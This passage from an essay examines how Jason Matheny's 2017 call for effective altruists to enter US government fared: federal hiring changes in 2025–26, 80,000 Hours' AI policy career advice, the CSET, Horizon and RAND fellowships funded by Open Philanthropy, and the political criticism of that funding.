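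A year later, in March 2026, the government began trying to attract young people again. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, launched an Early Career Talent Network to recruit for entry-level work in fields such as engineering and finance. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told Fortune (2026) that close to half the workforce was within ten years of retirement age. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that helps agencies recruit, welcomed easier ways into government but told Government Executive (2026) that they would not be enough if the jobs were less stable. In November Kupor visited Texas Christian University with the transportation secretary and urged students to apply, according to Newhouse (2026) in *OPM's federal hiring push runs up against young workers' waning interest*.

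Using personnel data through August 2026, Haddad (2026) found in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* that people were leaving at about the usual rate and that hiring was about a quarter below normal. Hiring varied widely between agencies. The Treasury, for example, had made about 200 permanent hires, when it would usually have made more than 6,000.

Matheny's claim that agencies struggle to fill good junior posts may therefore still be true, but less useful to applicants than it was in 2017. Fewer young people seem to want the jobs, but an agency can't hire for a post it isn't allowed to open. It makes sense to check whether a particular office is hiring before spending a year preparing to work there.

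Matheny recommended moving on after a few years, but staying longer may matter more now than it did. An analysis covered by Newhouse (2026), in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*, found that agencies replaced 20,600 of the people who took the government's deferred resignation offers. OPM disputed the findings and pointed out that about 85% of those who left had no replacement. Leaving does little harm when a capable successor takes over, but if the position stays empty, whatever good the person was doing probably stops.

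The two-year stint is also riskier. New federal employees usually spend their first year or two on probation, with weaker protection against dismissal, so someone on a short stint may be on probation the whole time. But a person who planned to leave anyway loses less by being fired than one who planned on thirty years and a pension.

### How much of the advice depends on the offices

Matheny's advice to work at USAID or the Office of Net Assessment depended on those offices keeping their money and authority. The case for budget jobs is more likely to last, because somebody has to write and approve a federal budget every year. The president's limits on agency hiring also don't apply to appropriations committee staff, because they work for Congress.

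Jobs at contractors and think tanks are less secure than they might seem. In 2023 Matheny told ChinaTalk that RAND's projects for the Office of Net Assessment were among its most interesting and effective, and two years later Hegseth cancelled that office's contracts. Matheny had also said that most of RAND's questions came from career civil servants who stayed from one administration to the next, but more than 60,000 civilian defence employees had left under Hegseth by late 2025, according to Defense One (2025).

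Technical knowledge, experience outside government and a reputation for kindness are useful in any of these places, and people keep them when an office closes. Working backwards from biographies still helps, but recent ones are now much more useful because some older routes have closed. For example, a senior official might have joined in 2005 through the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which no longer exists.

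## How far career advice and talent programmes followed him

Matheny ended his Harvard talk by referring listeners to 80,000 Hours and asking them to write to him. The effective altruism movement's website reprinted the talk and added a note on how to help, with links to 80,000 Hours' job board and its articles on party politics, the civil service and better decision-making in institutions. Two of those three articles were mainly about Britain, so American readers would have found little written advice through the links.

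Nobody knows how many people acted on the talk, and the best evidence is probably in Matheny's old emails. Published accounts by people who credit it with a change of career are hard to find, as are courses that assigned it. That doesn't prove much, because people who go into intelligence work have good reasons not to write about how they got there.

### The 2019 article

80,000 Hours published its guide to US AI policy careers in 2019, two years after the talk, and revised it in July 2023. When it announced the guide, 80,000 Hours said it had spoken to three senior US officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and various outside advisers and researchers, but didn't name them. In the acknowledgements, it thanks 27 people by name. Matheny isn't one of them, though he may be among the "many current and former US government employees"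 it also thanks.

One of the 27 is Tom Kalil, who could have supplied much of the same advice. Kalil spent 16 years in the White House under Presidents Clinton and Obama and had also spoken at EA Global. In a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (2019), he explained how to change what DARPA funds. DARPA had a $3.5 billion budget and stopped each project after about four years, so roughly a quarter of the money became available for new projects every year. As at IARPA, program managers propose the projects. Someone who wants DARPA to do more about engineered pathogens should therefore find a first-rate scientist with a good idea and convincing answers to the Heilmeier questions, and persuade them to move to Washington for four years.

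Matheny makes nearly the same argument. Either he or 80,000 Hours may have got it from the other, but more likely both reached it from knowing how these agencies work. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that he influenced 80,000 Hours.

Matheny and 80,000 Hours both tell people to move between government, companies, universities and think tanks. Both think government is short of people who understand technology, and 80,000 Hours reported hearing this complaint at every national security and technology conference it had attended. Both also recommend contracting. Matheny described it as a way to influence an agency from outside, while 80,000 Hours describes it as a way into one, because technical contractors who support DARPA's and IARPA's program managers often become program managers themselves.

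Matheny thought that even fairly junior officials could have enormous influence, but 80,000 Hours generally advises against entry-level jobs in the executive branch because climbing from the bottom is so hard. It prefers that people either work for Congress or first get a law degree or a relevant master's, which lets them start higher up.

Matheny and 80,000 Hours disagree less than it seems, because program managers don't start at the bottom either. Their views are harder to reconcile on junior budget officials, because Matheny was interested in what such an official could do this year, while 80,000 Hours was interested in where the job would lead. Slow promotion matters much less to someone who plans to leave after two to five years.

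80,000 Hours also prefers a policy job at a leading AI company, such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI, to a similarly senior one in Washington, whereas Matheny mostly recommended jobs in government. It argues that the companies matter more to AI in the short run and have fewer senior people, and that moving into government afterwards should be fairly easy.

### The estimate of 200 entrants

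Matheny didn't say how many effective altruists the government could use. 80,000 Hours made an estimate for AI policy:

entrants needed = senior people needed ÷ chance of reaching a senior post = 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200

It argued that at least 20 senior offices would probably be involved in AI policy, and that each should have a senior person who understands advanced AI. It then assumed that a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching such a position.

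Both inputs are guesses, and if the chance is 5% the answer doubles to 400. The estimate also ignores how long people stay in senior posts, because the 10% is only the chance of ever reaching one. In 80,000 Hours' promotion model, entrants spend an average of 6% of their careers in the senior ranks. At that rate, 200 entrants would fill about 12 senior posts at any one time, and it would take about 330 to fill 20. 80,000 Hours expects its readers to do better than average, which would lower the number needed.

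The estimate can't be much more precise than "a few hundred". 80,000 Hours itself points out that such a target doesn't account for what else those people could do with their careers, and that each newcomer adds less as the field grows.

### The advice since 2025

80,000 Hours published a fuller guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, in November 2025. Three of the five White House offices it recommends (OMB, the NSC and OSTP) were on Matheny's 2017 list, though anybody drawing up such a list would probably include them.

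The newer guide puts much more weight on timing. A policy window is a period, often short, when an event makes a previously unachievable political change possible. For example, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. 80,000 Hours tells people to build expertise and contacts before a window opens, as biosecurity specialists had done before Covid-19 suddenly put their advice in demand. Kalil used a window during the Ebola crisis to get money for a faster way of developing protection against new diseases into an emergency budget request, mainly because he thought it would help in later outbreaks.

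A two-year stint may be too short to follow this advice, because the opportunity may not come until the third year. Matheny's budget official doesn't have this problem, since there is a new budget every year.

In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* advised against paths that need long preparation, such as a PhD, especially for people who expect the key decisions on AI within a few years. That advice counts against becoming a program manager, the job Matheny knew best. A student who starts a science PhD in 2026 and then spends a few years in a laboratory might become one in about 2035. That may be soon enough for work on engineered viruses, but many people would expect it to be far too late for work on AI.

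80,000 Hours also worries more than Matheny did about people making things worse. Its separate career review, *AI policy in the US government*, rates the risk of accidental harm as higher in government than in most other AI governance work, because government is powerful and slow to correct mistakes. For instance, an official might tie AI safety to one political camp or hold back a very beneficial technology.

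Matheny's $10 billion example also leaves out the harm an official can do. If an official makes the spending 1% worse than a replacement would have, the harm comes to $100 million. The review adds that 80,000 Hours has not recommended many jobs at the Defense Department, where it sees significant potential for harm. Several of the offices Matheny recommended belonged to that department, so this is probably the sharpest departure from his list.

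An 80,000 Hours review warns that advice about particular agencies and jobs goes out of date quickly, but it still suggests the now-cancelled Presidential Management Fellows programme as a route into the White House.

### CSET, Horizon and RAND

Donors paid for many of the new jobs that people following this advice could apply for. The most important donor was Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. 80,000 Hours discloses in its AI policy article that Open Philanthropy was also its largest funder, so the same donors paid for the career advice and for several of the organisations it recommended.

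Matheny's founding of CSET in 2019 is the clearest case of him acting on his own advice, because there he could hire and train people with the mix of technical and policy knowledge that he had urged students to acquire. Between 2019 and 2021, CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, almost all of its funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). When Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, a Georgetown dean told staff that he had built CSET into "a major player" in its field, FedScoop reported. Farewell notes tend to be generous, so the White House's later use of CSET's analysis for the chip export controls is better evidence that the centre mattered.

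At the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets the government borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Buchanan became, in Semafor's words, "one of the key architects" of the chip controls. He is the best-documented example of a person Matheny brought into government, and the two already knew each other from work. This fits advice that officials gave 80,000 Hours for its 2019 article, which was to find someone who is rising fast, earn their trust and make yourself indispensable.

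Other people built the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in about 2022. Its policy fellowship offers funded, temporary placements in government offices, legislators' offices or think tanks. Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find placements of one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023). This length is at the short end of what Matheny recommended.

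Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures, another nonprofit run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Both figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. One of Horizon's founders and its senior director for programmes had worked at CSET, and Matheny sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time. He very likely influenced Horizon through these connections, but there is no sign that he designed it.

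RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, by contrast, began in 2023 under Matheny's leadership. Matheny said fellows' work for policymakers could bring them into contact with officials as senior as an assistant secretary of defense. In a 2024 letter to Matheny for the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Ted Cruz wrote that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI. One of the two grants Cruz cited was for fellowships and research on emerging technology.

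Evaluations of these programmes are hard to find. The Washington Examiner reported that many Horizon fellows get full-time job offers from their host offices or elsewhere in government. The offers show that officials find the fellows useful, but not that policy improved.

Fellowships do have one clear advantage in counterfactual impact. When Horizon pays the salary, a congressional office can take a fellow without giving up a member of staff. The office might otherwise have nobody who understands the technology, so a fellow is much more likely to make a difference than someone hired in place of another good candidate.

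### The political criticism

Critics object to this arrangement, in which an outside donor pays people who work on legislation. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) reported critics' fear that this network's interest in long-term risks would distract Congress. Three days later, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, put Open Philanthropy's spending on preventing harm from future AI models at more than $330 million. She argued that lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside this circle. An anonymous biosecurity researcher called the funders' presence in Washington "an epic infiltration" in a remark to Politico that VentureBeat repeated.

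Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. This is a more serious charge than being wrong about AI, because Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic shares, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This addresses the concern about his personal profit, but the charity still gains if Anthropic does well.

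Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology, and that host offices direct the fellows' work. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. But Horizon could affect policy even if it chose fellows neutrally, because its donors decided that Congress needed more people who know about AI rather than about another subject, such as housing.

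Matheny and the critics agree that a few well-placed people can change a great deal. Fifteen fellows is a small number in a Congress of 535 members, and it would hardly matter who paid them if junior staff had little influence. Anyone who accepts Matheny's argument should also care who selects and pays these people.

In his September 2024 letter, Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's part in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. He noted that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress, and he described RAND's links to Open Philanthropy, Horizon and Anthropic. He overstated some of these links, calling Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, though its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but VentureBeat reported that he had left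 it at the end of 2023.

Cruz was right that RAND had been involved in the order. A RAND spokesperson later said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting it but RAND researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked. Matheny had told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed a forthcoming executive action and new export controls.

In September 2025, Fox News traced all this back to the Harvard talk. Its article *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted an unnamed former Defense Department official, who said that since the talk Matheny had "been very deliberate about inserting personnel" who shared his fears about AI. The official added that Matheny had carried out every one of the talk's calls to action. This seems to be the strongest claim anyone has made for the talk's influence, and it comes from an anonymous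 opponent.

Some of it is true. Matheny did publicly urge effective altruists to work in government, at contractors and at think tanks, and he went on to run two think tanks and hire a colleague into the White House. But Fox named nobody he had placed for their views on AI. The claim about "every single one" of his calls to action can't be right either, because one of them was for people who care about animal welfare to work at the Department of Agriculture, and he hasn't been placing them there. AI was one of many risks in the talk, and he spent more time on viruses.

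RAND's spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny believed in a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service, and that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approaches AI. That may describe RAND fairly, since it has about 2,000 staff and studies subjects as varied as schools and Taiwan, but it understates Matheny's own motives, which clearly include reducing the risk of extinction.

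In April 2026 the Washington Examiner used government documents to describe how Matheny had hired Buchanan. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had also used the 1970 law to hire AI experts. The documents support Buchanan on one point, because they show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for continuing to pay him, so taxpayers rather than donors bore the cost.

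Others have defended the donors. Adelstein, a supporter of effective altruism, told Fortune (2025) that some wealthy people thinking AI is a serious risk "isn't an argument against it". He is right, but Stretton's complaint about who pays congressional staff would stand even if everybody agreed that AI is dangerous.

Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that by September 2026 leading figures in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism by name. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that critics called the attacks a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI.

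In 2017 Matheny could address effective altruists by that name when he invited them to work in government. 80,000 Hours later warned that one member's misconduct in office could hurt others from the movement who wanted to work with government. Now an applicant's connection to effective altruism may be enough to keep them from getting a job in the executive branch, even if nobody has done anything wrong.
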